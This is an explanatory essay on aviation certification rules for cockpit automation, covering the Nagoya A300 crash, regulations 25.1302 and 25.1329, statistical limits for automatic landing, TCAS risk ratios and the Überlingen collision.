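At Warsaw, the braking systems were in working order but stayed locked out while the pilots tried to stop. Seven months later, at Nagoya in Japan, the crew of another Airbus pushed against an autopilot that was also in working order, and 264 people died. Rules about failure give only limited help with such accidents. The authorities later adopted two rules that help more: 25.1329, which covers autopilots and related equipment, and 25.1302, which covers all the equipment pilots use from their seats.

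### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an A300-600 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya with 271 people on board and the first officer flying by hand. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the trouble began when the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The lever selects go-around mode, which increases thrust and calls for a climb. The captain noticed, said "disengage it", and told the first officer to get back down to the correct approach path.

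Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, both autopilots came on with go-around mode still selected. The cockpit recording does not explain why they came on. From then on, the horizontal stabilizer and the elevators, both on the tail, worked against each other. The stabilizer is a large surface that tilts slowly to balance the aircraft, an adjustment pilots call trimming. The elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the stabilizer's rear edge, move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column.

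1. The first officer pushed the column forward, and the elevators moved to lower the nose.
2. The autopilots were in a mode that called for a climb, so they tilted the stabilizer to raise the nose.
3. The column resisted strongly, but the captain wanted to continue the landing, so the first officer kept pushing.
4. The push did not disconnect the autopilots or stop them trimming, and the stabilizer moved almost to its limit.

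For a while the two effects roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft kept descending towards the runway. The autopilots were off again after about 30 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. A protective function then increased thrust because the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On an aircraft with engines under its wings, extra thrust also pushes the nose up.

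| Seconds after the go lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust increases at about 1,070 feet |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| 31 | Stabilizer has moved from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up |
| 57 | Captain takes over at about 510 feet, with the elevators near their nose-down limit |
| 66 | Thrust increases sharply again and a steep climb begins |
| 86 | Aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet and starts to dive |
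| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors, none of which was a broken component. Several concern the crew, who coordinated poorly and did not understand the mode well enough. Others concern the design. A pilot moving the thrust levers normally could catch the go lever, and no warning actively alerted the crew to the stabilizer's position.

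Airbus had already developed a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had classed the modification as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it. The aircraft at Nagoya was above 500 feet whenever its autopilots were on, so the modification would very probably have disconnected them. France made the modification mandatory four months after the accident.

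The manual already warned pilots that pushing against the autopilot did not cancel its trim commands, and that this could be hazardous in landing and go-around modes, so the autopilot did what its designers expected. But safe use depended on a pilot remembering a caution about a rarely used mode during a difficult approach. The Commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for such situations, and asked the French authority and Airbus to review the design, taking into account how people behave under stress.

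### The 1996 human factors team

The FAA set up a team to find out whether the problem went beyond one type of aircraft. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covers automated airliners from several manufacturers. The team read accident and incident reports, research papers, and reports that pilots had voluntarily submitted to a NASA-run system. It also met manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and researchers.

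The team found that pilots did not always understand what the automation could do or how its modes worked, and that they differed over when to switch it off in unusual situations. Crews also lost track of the current mode, or of the aircraft's path, speed and distance from terrain. These weaknesses existed to varying degrees across the aircraft in the study, regardless of manufacturer, operator or whether the type had been in an accident. The team made 51 recommendations and criticised how design, training and regulation dealt with human performance.

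Such evidence cannot show how often pilots lose track of a mode, because nobody reports uneventful flights. But it makes the Nagoya crash hard to blame on one airline's training or one manufacturer's autopilot logic.

### What 25.1302 requires

Before there was a general rule on crew error, authorities dealt with designs that made such errors more likely under broad provisions such as 25.1301, with little guidance on how to apply them. A working group advising the FAA recommended a general rule in June 2004. Europe adopted it in 2006, and the United States followed with the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013).

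The basic requirement of 25.1302 is that each item of equipment, alone and in combination with the rest of the cockpit, must let trained pilots safely perform the tasks that go with its intended function. Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that those tasks need. Paragraph (b) requires the controls and information to be clear, precise enough for the task, and accessible in proportion to how urgently and how often pilots need them. If safety depends on pilots knowing the effects of their own actions, the equipment must make those effects apparent. At Nagoya, the captain twice mentioned go-around mode, so the crew had some information about it, but they had no active alert that the first officer's pushing and the autopilots' trimming were putting the aircraft badly out of balance.

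Paragraph (c) requires that equipment behave predictably and unambiguously where its behaviour matters to the pilots' work, and that pilots be able to intervene. Under the FAA's guidance on the rule, AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), pilots should be able to know what a system is doing and why, though they need not know its computer code. Displays for automated systems should show the current mode, what the system is trying to achieve, and what it will do next. The guidance also warns about actions whose effects depend on the mode. Pushing against the autopilot of an A300 is an example, since the aircraft's manual described it as hazardous in only two modes.

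The guidance exempts from paragraph (c) systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as engine controls and yaw dampers (which suppress side-to-side swings). The exemption is reasonable for equipment that stays in the background, but a system that pilots never operate can still surprise them if it moves a control surface they are relying on.

Even good crews make mistakes with good equipment, so paragraph (d) requires the design to help them manage those mistakes, to the extent practicable. The design can help pilots notice and reverse an error, make the error's effects obvious while keeping the aircraft safe, discourage the error with a guard or a confirmation step, or prevent its effects. Too much protection can be dangerous, though. If an engine's shutdown control had too many guards, a crew with an engine fire might not be able to shut the engine down in time.

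### Trained crews and excluded errors

The rule assumes that pilots have the required qualifications and have trained on the equipment, so the designer does not have to compensate for poor training. But the FAA also says that authorities used to accept error-prone designs because training or procedures were expected to deal with the risk, and that this was often inappropriate. The two positions are compatible, but the boundary between them is hard to draw. An applicant whose autopilot used the A300's logic could argue that a trained crew would know the caution in the manual. The authority could answer that a caution about a rare situation is a poor substitute for an autopilot that disconnects.

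Paragraph (d) excludes four kinds of error: lapses of skill in flying by hand, malicious acts, reckless acts, and acts under violence or threat. Some deliberate acts are still covered. For example, if a crew ignores a genuine alert because earlier false alarms led them to distrust it, the FAA treats that as an error in good faith, and the applicant must deal with it. Mitsubishi Aircraft asked the FAA to remove this example, and Cessna thought the emphasis should be on reducing false alarms. The FAA kept it because the crew's mistaken belief may result from the design.

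### What a statement of intended function must contain

The rule refers to all tasks associated with the intended function, so the applicant has to describe the tasks as well as the function. The FAA gives "enhance situation awareness" as an example of an inadequate description of a new display's intended function, because terrain displays, side-view displays and the main flight instruments all do that in different ways.

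A weather display offers a useful contrast. CATA (2018), a paper by the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, contains a sample entry for a display that shows weather from the side. An adequate statement based on that entry might read:

> The display shows a side view of the weather along the planned route, up to 100 nautical miles ahead. Pilots use it to judge whether they can pass above or below a storm. They read it together with the navigation display, which shows weather from above, up to 300 miles ahead. They do not use the side view alone to plan longer diversions.

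From this, an authority can see what pilots will decide, what other information they need, and where they could go wrong. For example, a pilot might see a clear side view and assume that the route is clear beyond 100 miles. The authorities' sample lists the difference in range as a possible source of confusion and includes a test objective to check that crews interpret the weather correctly, including when only the side view is available.

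The FAA's guidance lists questions for checking such a statement, including whether each feature has a stated purpose, what decisions and actions the pilots will base on that feature, and what the applicant has assumed about the operating environment and the pilots' abilities. The statement should be about as detailed as a pilot's handbook, and more detailed for novel or complex equipment. For the A300's autopilot, an adequate description of the tasks would have had to include how a pilot gets out of go-around mode and continues a landing.

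### Showing compliance without a probability

The amount of evidence required depends on how new and complex the equipment is and how closely it interacts with other systems. For a familiar device, the applicant may only need to describe it or show that it resembles one the authority has already approved. But two features that worked well on separate aircraft may conflict when a manufacturer puts them in the same cockpit.

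Other questions require analysis or trials. An applicant can use drawings and body measurements to check that pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the controls. The applicant has to watch pilots use a new autopilot mode to find out whether they understand it. In an evaluation, the applicant may use a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft that differs from the final design, usually without an FAA official present. A test requires equipment that conforms to the design under approval, and an FAA official attends.

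None of this produces an error rate comparable to the limits in 25.1309(b), because crew errors are as hard to predict here as in the failure analysis. The FAA also considers it not feasible to set a permitted frequency of error in trials. A trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy, and errors may result from bad design, too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario.

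The numbers of crews are also far too small. If one crew in 100 would make a particular error, the chance of seeing it at least once in a trial with five independent crews is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If 1% of crews would make an error, a trial would need 299 crews to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trial with five crews has about a 5% chance of missing even an error that 45% of crews would make. Small trials are good for finding problems, but they cannot support a claim that an error is rare.

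### Predictive human error analysis

Evaluators can also work through the pilots' tasks and ask what could go wrong with each, instead of waiting for errors in a simulator. The guidance for 25.1302 allows such an analysis but gives no detailed method. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, published one in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), after reviewing the human-factors recommendations that followed the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The method is a suggestion from industry that the authorities do not require.

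The team should include pilots and specialists in human factors, system design and system safety. They first break the crew's work into tasks, then check each task against a list of possible errors, such as omitting it, doing it too early or late, using the wrong control, or misreading information. For each plausible error, they describe what would happen in each phase of flight if nothing prevented or corrected it, and classify the severity on the scale used for failure conditions. They then classify the severity again, taking into account the protections in the design.

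The protections do not all count in the same way. The right-hand column below applies them to Nagoya as an illustration.

| Effect of the protection | Can it reduce the severity rating? | Possible protection at Nagoya |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the error from affecting the aircraft | Yes | Autopilot disconnects when a pilot pushes hard against it |
| Helps pilots notice and correct the error | Yes | Alert when the stabilizer keeps moving or nears its limit |
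| Helps pilots manage effects they cannot fully undo | Yes | Enough control to recover from the steep climb |
| Makes the error less likely | No | Go lever that is harder to catch by accident |

A pilot error in normal conditions is acceptable if its remaining severity is major or less. If the severity is hazardous or catastrophic, more protection is needed. Once the team has tried every practicable protection, it may still accept the error by showing that the error is not "reasonably expected in service". There is no fixed severity limit for errors pilots make while responding to a failure, because the failure may already be hazardous by itself.

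The method therefore doesn't use a numerical probability, but it still requires a judgement about likelihood for the worst errors. This is understandable, because almost any control could cause a disaster if a pilot used it badly enough. But it means that the assessment of the most dangerous errors can depend on the part of the analysis that is hardest to measure.

GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, which makes the work manageable but could miss a case like Nagoya. An analyst starting with the go lever might assume that the crew would cancel the mode, and so rate the error as minor. At Nagoya, the danger arose after the autopilots were engaged in the wrong mode and the first officer kept pushing the control column. Protections against error also need to be checked in normal use. GAMA's example of a protection is logic that prevents thrust reversers from deploying in flight, and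 similar logic delayed the reversers at Warsaw.

### The flight guidance rule

Paragraph 25.1329 applies only to flight guidance. This includes the autopilot, automatic thrust control, and the flight director, which shows pilots the movements they should make. The American text dates from 2006 and is much more specific than 25.1302. Pilots must have quick ways to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust. The system must show its current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and changes between modes. The position of a selector switch is not enough to indicate the mode, because the system may have changed modes since the pilot set the switch.

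Paragraphs (l) and (g) are especially relevant to Nagoya. Under (l), the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it. Under (g), flight guidance may not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or cause hazardous deviations from its path. This applies both in fault-free operation and after a malfunction, assuming that the pilot starts to correct the problem within a reasonable time.

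An applicant with the A300's original autopilot logic could argue under 25.1302 that trained pilots would find it predictable. Paragraph (l) would leave little room for that argument, because pushing against the autopilot created a hazard whether or not the manual mentioned it. The authorities could be this precise because the function was familiar and an accident had shown what to prohibit. For a new kind of equipment, they may have only the general rule. GAMA also notes that the flight guidance rule and its guidance require simulator or flight tests to validate some assumptions in an automatic flight system's functional hazard assessment.

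### Judgement and the authorities' joint paper

When the FAA proposed 25.1302, Cessna called its content good and valuable but objected to its "highly subjective criteria". The company expected different authorities, and even different offices of one authority, to disagree about what complied. The FAA replied that disagreement came from having no criteria, and that the common text and guidance would reduce it.

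Cessna's prediction was largely right. By 2018, according to CATA, authorities with nearly identical rules were applying them differently. In Europe, applicants demonstrated most compliance during development, when problems were easier to fix. The FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the finished system. Some other authorities were reluctant to give credit for trials on unfinished equipment, so in extreme cases compliance could depend on a single evaluation at the end. Some applicants looked only at workload, although a pilot can misunderstand a system without being busy.

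The four authorities signed their agreed response in 2022. They generally do not accept a strategy based on one final test. Trials should begin early and continue as the design changes, and an unfinished simulator can provide valid evidence if its differences from the final design do not affect the result. A set of trials should use at least three to five crews, and more if practicable. The crews should have a wide range of experience and should not know in advance which failures or events they will face.

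The paper also specifies how to collect evidence. A trained observer should record hesitation, unexpected strategies and what the pilots say to each other, as well as mistakes. Afterwards, the observer should ask the crew about their reasoning without suggesting an answer. Questionnaires alone are inadequate because pilots do not notice all their own errors. At Nagoya, for instance, a questionnaire about the autopilot could have covered only the trim movement that the crew had noticed.

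These measures should make the evidence better and more comparable between authorities, but they do less to settle how much confusion is acceptable. Applicants must correct problems that break a rule or may affect safety, but they may leave other problems uncorrected if they document the reasons and the responsible authority assesses them. Two competent authorities could watch the same five crews hesitate over a display and still disagree about whether it needs a redesign.

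## Automatic landing: separate limits for normal performance and for failures

Authorities who watch crews use a new display have no numerical limit on how much confusion is acceptable, but they do have numerical limits for automatic landing. Even when every component works, an aircraft that lands itself will touch down a little early on some days and a little late on others. Authorities limit how often it may land in the wrong place, and they have separate limits for failures.

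The automatic landing system follows two radio beams from an instrument landing system on the ground. One beam marks the runway's centre line and the other a descent path of about three degrees. Close to the ground, the automatic landing system measures height with a radio altimeter, raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare) and touches down. In the poorest visibility (Category III), the pilots may not see the runway until they are below 100 feet or already on it, so they have little or no time to correct a landing that is going slightly wrong.

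### Limits for a system with no failure

CS-AWO, the European specification for all-weather operations, covers performance and failure conditions under separate headings. Under the performance heading, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities for five unwanted outcomes. The runway threshold is the start of the usable runway.

| Outcome of an automatic landing | Average risk | Limit risk |
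|---|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 200 ft past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far down the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 2,700 ft) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 3,000 ft) |
| Outer landing gear more than 70 ft from the centre line of a 150 ft runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Bank steep enough for a wing tip, engine or propeller to touch the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

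The structural row covers hard landings. An applicant can comply by showing that the sideways load on the landing gear stays within its limit and that the aircraft sinks at touchdown no faster than 10 feet per second or the rate used to certify its structure, whichever is higher.

The American counterpart is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026. It has the same five average figures, which apply to fault-free equipment in "nominal" conditions. These include rare but normal weather, such as unusually strong wind.

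Each figure applies per automatic landing. EASA requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing, so an applicant may not average the risk over manual landings as well. If one landing in 50 were automatic, averaging over all landings would make a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ look like 10⁻⁶.

### Average risk and limit risk

For the average risk, everything that affects the landing varies as it would in service, including wind, turbulence, weight, flap setting, the quality of the radio beams and the tolerances of the equipment. For the limit risk, the analyst holds one of these at its worst value and lets the others vary. (For wind, EASA adjusts the acceptable figure according to how often winds of that strength occur.)

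The second test is there because an average can hide a bad case. Suppose that 1% of landings are on runways with an awkward slope, where the chance of landing short is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and that the chance elsewhere is 4 × 10⁻⁷. These figures are illustrative. The average is

0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.99 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷,

which is just acceptable. But everyone who flies to one of the awkward runways faces five times the limit risk. The applicant would have to improve the system or accept a restriction in the flight manual.

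The limit test also leaves some risks unchecked, because it sets only one variable to its worst value. A heavy aircraft landing with the maximum tailwind on a sloping runway could face a higher risk than either column allows.

### Estimating the tails of the distribution

Applicants cannot demonstrate by flight testing that the risk of landing short is below one in a million. To be 95% confident of that, they would need about three million landings with none short, and a typical test programme has about 100. They therefore use a computer simulation that runs much faster than real time. For each simulated landing, it draws a wind, a weight, a beam error and so on from their expected distributions, then calculates where the aircraft touches down. After enough runs, the analyst can count the landings outside the limits, or fit a curve to the results and calculate the area in its tails.

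Both authorities' guidance includes a hypothetical aircraft that touches down on average 1,500 feet past the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. The point 200 feet past the threshold is 1,300 feet, or about 5.9 standard deviations, short of the average. If touchdowns follow a normal distribution, the chance of landing before that point is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, far below the limit of 10⁻⁶. This result is very sensitive to the standard deviation, however.

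| Standard deviation of touchdown distance | Distance from average to the 200 ft point | Probability of landing short |
|---|---|---|
| 220 ft | 5.9 standard deviations | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 250 ft | 5.2 standard deviations | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 300 ft | 4.3 standard deviations | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Increasing the standard deviation by about a third, from 220 to 300 feet, raises the risk roughly 4,000 times and takes the aircraft over the limit. A sample of 100 landings can only establish the standard deviation to within about 15%, so test flights alone would not be enough to reliably distinguish the first row from the second. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, and 100 landings provide almost no evidence of whether that assumption holds five standard deviations from the mean.

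Engineers instead use the flights to check the simulation, comparing the recorded path, sink rate and touchdown point with what the simulation produces for the same conditions. The applicant aims to fly in the strongest steady winds for which it wants approval, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Because those winds may not occur during testing, both authorities can accept at least four landings at 80% or more of the intended limit. EASA also requires the system to show satisfactory margins in those landings and in simulation at the full limit. The FAA expects the applicant to have made its best effort to find winds at the full limit.

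The authorities also limit how far an applicant may use simulation to extrapolate from flight tests. For high airports, where thin air makes an aircraft land at a higher speed, an applicant that has flown tests at 5,000 feet may use simulation to obtain approval up to 8,000 feet. The allowance shrinks with altitude, and at 11,000 feet simulation does not count toward approval.

### The separate budget for failures

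For failures, EASA refers applicants to 25.1309 and its severity scale, and adds requirements that depend on the type of system. A fail-passive system may stop working after a failure, but it must not push the aircraft off its path when it does. The pilots then land by hand or abandon the landing. In the last part of the approach, such a system may lose its ability to land automatically no more than once in 1,000 approaches. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single failure, and its total loss near the ground must be extremely remote (10⁻⁷ or less). The FAA requires total loss without a warning to be extremely improbable (10⁻⁹ or less, here per flight hour or per landing).

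The FAA allows the applicant to count only the time in which a failure matters. For a fail-operational system, that time is the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, or about 17 seconds at 12 feet per second. A computer that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing in those 17 seconds. The applicant must also account for latent failures already present when the descent began.

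So ordinary variation may put the aircraft short of the 200-foot point once in a million landings, while malfunctions that give no warning and prevent both a safe landing and a go-around must be a thousand times rarer. The stricter limit for malfunctions makes sense even though the FAA's definition of a safe landing in the failure analysis uses the same 200-foot point, because ordinary variation usually puts the aircraft only slightly short, whereas a malfunction can put it anywhere. In a system that only just met the 10⁻⁶ limit, with the same average and a normal distribution, about 98% of the short landings would still be on the runway.

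Separate limits also prevent a manufacturer from using good normal performance to offset unreliable equipment. The example aircraft uses only 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ of its allowance for landing short. Under a single combined limit of 10⁻⁶, its manufacturer could allot nearly all the rest to equipment failures, and undetected malfunctions could be hundreds of times more frequent than the present rules allow.

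The FAA counts failures and poor performance together in one target. In about 100 test approaches, at least 95% of those that descend below 500 feet should end in a successful landing, and a go-around counts against the system whichever of the two caused it. The target can be this lenient because a go-around is normally safe.

### Satellite guidance with and without a fault

Some aircraft can use satellite navigation instead of the radio beams. Several reference receivers at precisely surveyed positions at the airport measure the errors in the satellite signals, and a ground station broadcasts corrections. The aircraft's receiver must calculate a bound on the remaining error, called the protection level. If the vertical protection level exceeds 10 metres, the guidance is not available for landing.

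The receiver calculates the bound under two hypotheses. Under the fault-free hypothesis, all the reference receivers work and the error is ordinary noise, so the bound is a multiple of the noise's standard deviation σ. The FAA's model uses a multiplier of 5.762, which a normally distributed error exceeds about eight times in a billion. If σ is 1.2 metres, the bound is

5.762 × 1.2 ≈ 6.9 metres.

Under the faulted hypothesis, one reference receiver has failed and nobody knows which. The ground station broadcasts how much the corrections would change if it left out each receiver in turn. The aircraft's equipment converts each change into a vertical distance B and adds a margin for noise in the remaining receivers. The multiplier for this margin is smaller, about 2.9, because a receiver failure is itself rare. If B is 4 metres and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres (both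 illustrative), the bound is

4 + 2.9 × 1.4 ≈ 8.1 metres.

The equipment uses the largest bound, here 8.1 metres. Keeping the hypotheses separate matters because a failed receiver can shift every position in the same direction for the whole approach, an error that a model of random noise describes poorly.

When the FAA assesses the landing itself, it gives no credit for the rarity of a fault. The applicant must assume that a satellite or reference receiver has gone wrong and may count only the chance that the monitors miss it. For every possible size of error,

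P(unsafe landing, given the error) × P(monitors miss the error) < 10⁻⁵.

The next table applies this to the example aircraft and a satellite fault. It uses the FAA's assumptions that the satellite geometry multiplies the range error by five and that the aircraft descends at three degrees. At that angle, each metre of vertical error moves the touchdown point by about 19 metres.

| Error in one satellite's range | Touchdown moves short by | Chance of landing short | Highest permitted chance of missing the error | Product |
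|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 235 ft | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.3 m | 407 ft | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.039 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.7 m | 845 ft | 0.019 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 m | 1,565 ft | 0.89 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The aircraft passes in every row because the monitors almost always catch the large, dangerous errors, and the small errors they may miss do little harm. The applicant repeats the assessment for a failed reference receiver, using the detection performance of the aircraft's own monitor. In a further test, the aircraft must still be able to land safely or go around with the worst undetected errors that are not extremely improbable and everything else normal.

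### Why landing can have such limits

Landing is a single task whose result engineers can measure in feet. The things that disturb it are mostly physical and familiar, and the authorities have agreed on a list of them. They also agree on what counts as a bad landing, partly because much of that depends on the runway's dimensions. On a runway 150 feet wide, a wheel 70 feet from the centre line is 5 feet from the edge. Engineers could set similar limits for other functions that make mistakes when nothing has failed, including some neural networks, but only where they can describe the task, the conditions and the bad outcome this precisely.

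Even for landing, the calculated risk depends on whether the simulated conditions match those in service. One of the FAA's three accepted wind models relies on about 2,000 reports from UK airlines' worldwide operations. A sample of that size provides very little information about winds that occur once in 100,000 landings. The flight manual's wind limits reduce the problem, because a crew should not rely on the system in fog when the wind exceeds those limits. But turbulence and sudden changes of wind can still be worse than the model predicts when the average wind is within limits.

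The accepted models also disagree about turbulence. For a given wind speed, one has vertical turbulence about 40% weaker than the model the authorities derived it from. They made the change after simulator trials with pilots, in which the weaker turbulence proved more representative of Category III approaches. The change may well be right, but applicants may choose which model to use, and a modest change in the spread of touchdowns has a very large effect on the probability of extreme ones. If a system passes with only one of the models, that is weak evidence that it is safe.

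Terrain raises a similar problem because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below the aircraft. Both authorities ask applicants to examine a sloping runway, a runway behind a 20-foot sea wall, and a hilltop runway with ground rising towards it at 12.5%. On a three-degree approach over that hill, the measured height falls more than three times as fast as it would over flat ground, so a system relying on this reading could misjudge the flare. Because three profiles cannot represent every airport, the FAA also recommends examining known airports with irregular terrain where operators intend to use the system, and conducting special evaluations at difficult ones. For a particular runway, EASA lets applicants use the limit risk as the criterion, since the slope and terrain there are known and no longer part of an average.

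Experience in service offers a further check. The FAA (1971) called accumulating such experience an essential part of moving to lower visibility. Touchdown records from 10,000 automatic landings would establish the standard deviation to within about 1.5%, which is precise enough to reveal that a simulation used winds that were much too gentle. But 10,000 landings would be far too few to confirm a risk of one in a million directly.

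## Collision avoidance: risk created when the equipment works correctly

An automatic landing system with no fault will occasionally land an aircraft short of the runway, and the authorities limit how often this may happen. Collision avoidance equipment raises a harder problem, because most of the aircraft it advises would have passed each other safely anyway. Even when it works exactly as designed, its advice can therefore cause a collision.

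### How TCAS chooses between climbing and descending

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last resort for when air traffic control has not kept two aircraft apart. It works independently of ground equipment. The unit on board interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It measures each aircraft's distance and bearing from the replies, then estimates how long the aircraft will take to reach its closest point. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the warning times above 20,000 feet. Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest point and a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", 35 seconds before it.

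According to the FAA, the unit issues an advisory only when two aircraft are close horizontally and are also at nearly the same altitude or about to reach it. The unit then compares a climb with a descent to find a manoeuvre that gives a vertical gap of at least 300 to 700 feet, if possible without making the aircraft cross altitudes. The calculation assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. In the 30 seconds left after that delay, the manoeuvre moves the aircraft by about 700 feet.

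If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate over a data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Later advice can strengthen, weaken or reverse the manoeuvre.

### How correct advice can create a near collision

TCAS projects the other aircraft's path from its recent movement and has no information about what the other pilot intends. Suppose an airliner is flying level, and a business jet 900 feet below it is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. They are 25 seconds from their closest approach, which leaves the airliner time to climb or descend by about 460 feet. The jet's pilot plans to level off 500 feet below the airliner. The figures are illustrative.

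| Airliner's response | Vertical gap if the jet keeps climbing | Vertical gap if the jet levels off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 ft | 500 ft |
| Climb | 110 ft | 960 ft |
| Descend | 810 ft | 40 ft |

On the information available, descending is clearly the better choice. But then the jet levels off. If the crew follows the advice to the end, it passes 40 feet from an aircraft it would otherwise have missed by 500 feet. Analysts call this a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. TCAS may detect the level-off and change its advice in time, but its altitude estimates lag behind sudden manoeuvres.

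### The risk ratio

The usual measure of a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision, with the system) ÷ P(near mid-air collision, without it).

Both probabilities are for the same set of encounters. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every near collision. The ratio is made up of unresolved risk, from near collisions that happen with or without the system, and induced risk, from those that happen only with it.

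The table compares two hypothetical systems over the same million encounters, 1,000 of which would end in a near collision if neither aircraft had collision avoidance equipment.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions prevented | 920 | 970 |
| Unresolved | 80 | 30 |
| Induced | 20 | 50 |
| Risk ratio | (80 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10 | (30 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.08 |

System B has the better ratio, although it creates two and a half times as many near collisions as System A. Reporting only the total hides that difference. Induced near collisions are also hard to eliminate because they have so many chances to occur. In this example, 999,000 of the million encounters would have ended safely without any advice.

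### Encounter models and published results

Near collisions are too rare for analysts to measure these ratios in service, so they use encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. A computer draws encounters from a model and simulates each one with and without TCAS.

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot response. The model was based on nine months of American radar data, covering about 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of the simulated encounters ended in a near collision.

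The next table shows their results alongside earlier ones from a European model, which covered the new reversal logic but not the rest of version 7.1. It also gives the limits in *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2014), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.

| Situation | ICAO's limit | American model | Induced part, American model | European model |
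|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 4% | 1.59% | 0.31% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS but one crew ignores it | 32% | 9.61% | 4.27% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 18% | 12.29% | Not reported | 22.1% |

The last European figure is above ICAO's limit, but it does not show a breach, because the limit applies to ICAO's own standard set of encounters. It does show how much the ratio depends on the traffic. In the American model, 60% to 75% of the aircraft were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and TCAS works better with aircraft in level flight. The models also cover only pairs of aircraft. Tang, Piera and Guasch warn that TCAS may induce collisions in congested airspace, where a crew avoiding one aircraft can come close to another.

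All the ratios in the table describe the logic alone, because the simulated pilots either respond exactly as the design assumes or ignore the advice completely. The *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European research programme SESAR, states that real pilots often do not respond quite as TCAS expects, which reduces the system's benefit.

A rough calculation indicates how much this could matter. Suppose each crew follows its advice 80% of the time, independently of the other, and that TCAS makes no difference when neither crew responds. Using the American figures, the ratio becomes

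0.64 × 1.59% + 0.32 × 9.61% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 8.1%.

That is five times the ratio for two crews who always respond. A manufacturer could accurately quote 1.59%, but an airline would be badly misled if it took that figure as the protection its passengers receive.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. The aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles.

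| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot starts descending |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
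| 0 | Aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The BFU found no evidence that either TCAS unit had malfunctioned. The Boeing was roughly 50 feet lower, so the units issued an instruction to descend to its crew and an instruction to climb to the Tupolev's. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed these instructions.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, although one of its pilots pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but it also described air traffic control instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement. The investigators regarded these unclear and partly contradictory rules as a cause of the accident.

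The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Even so, the investigators concluded that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

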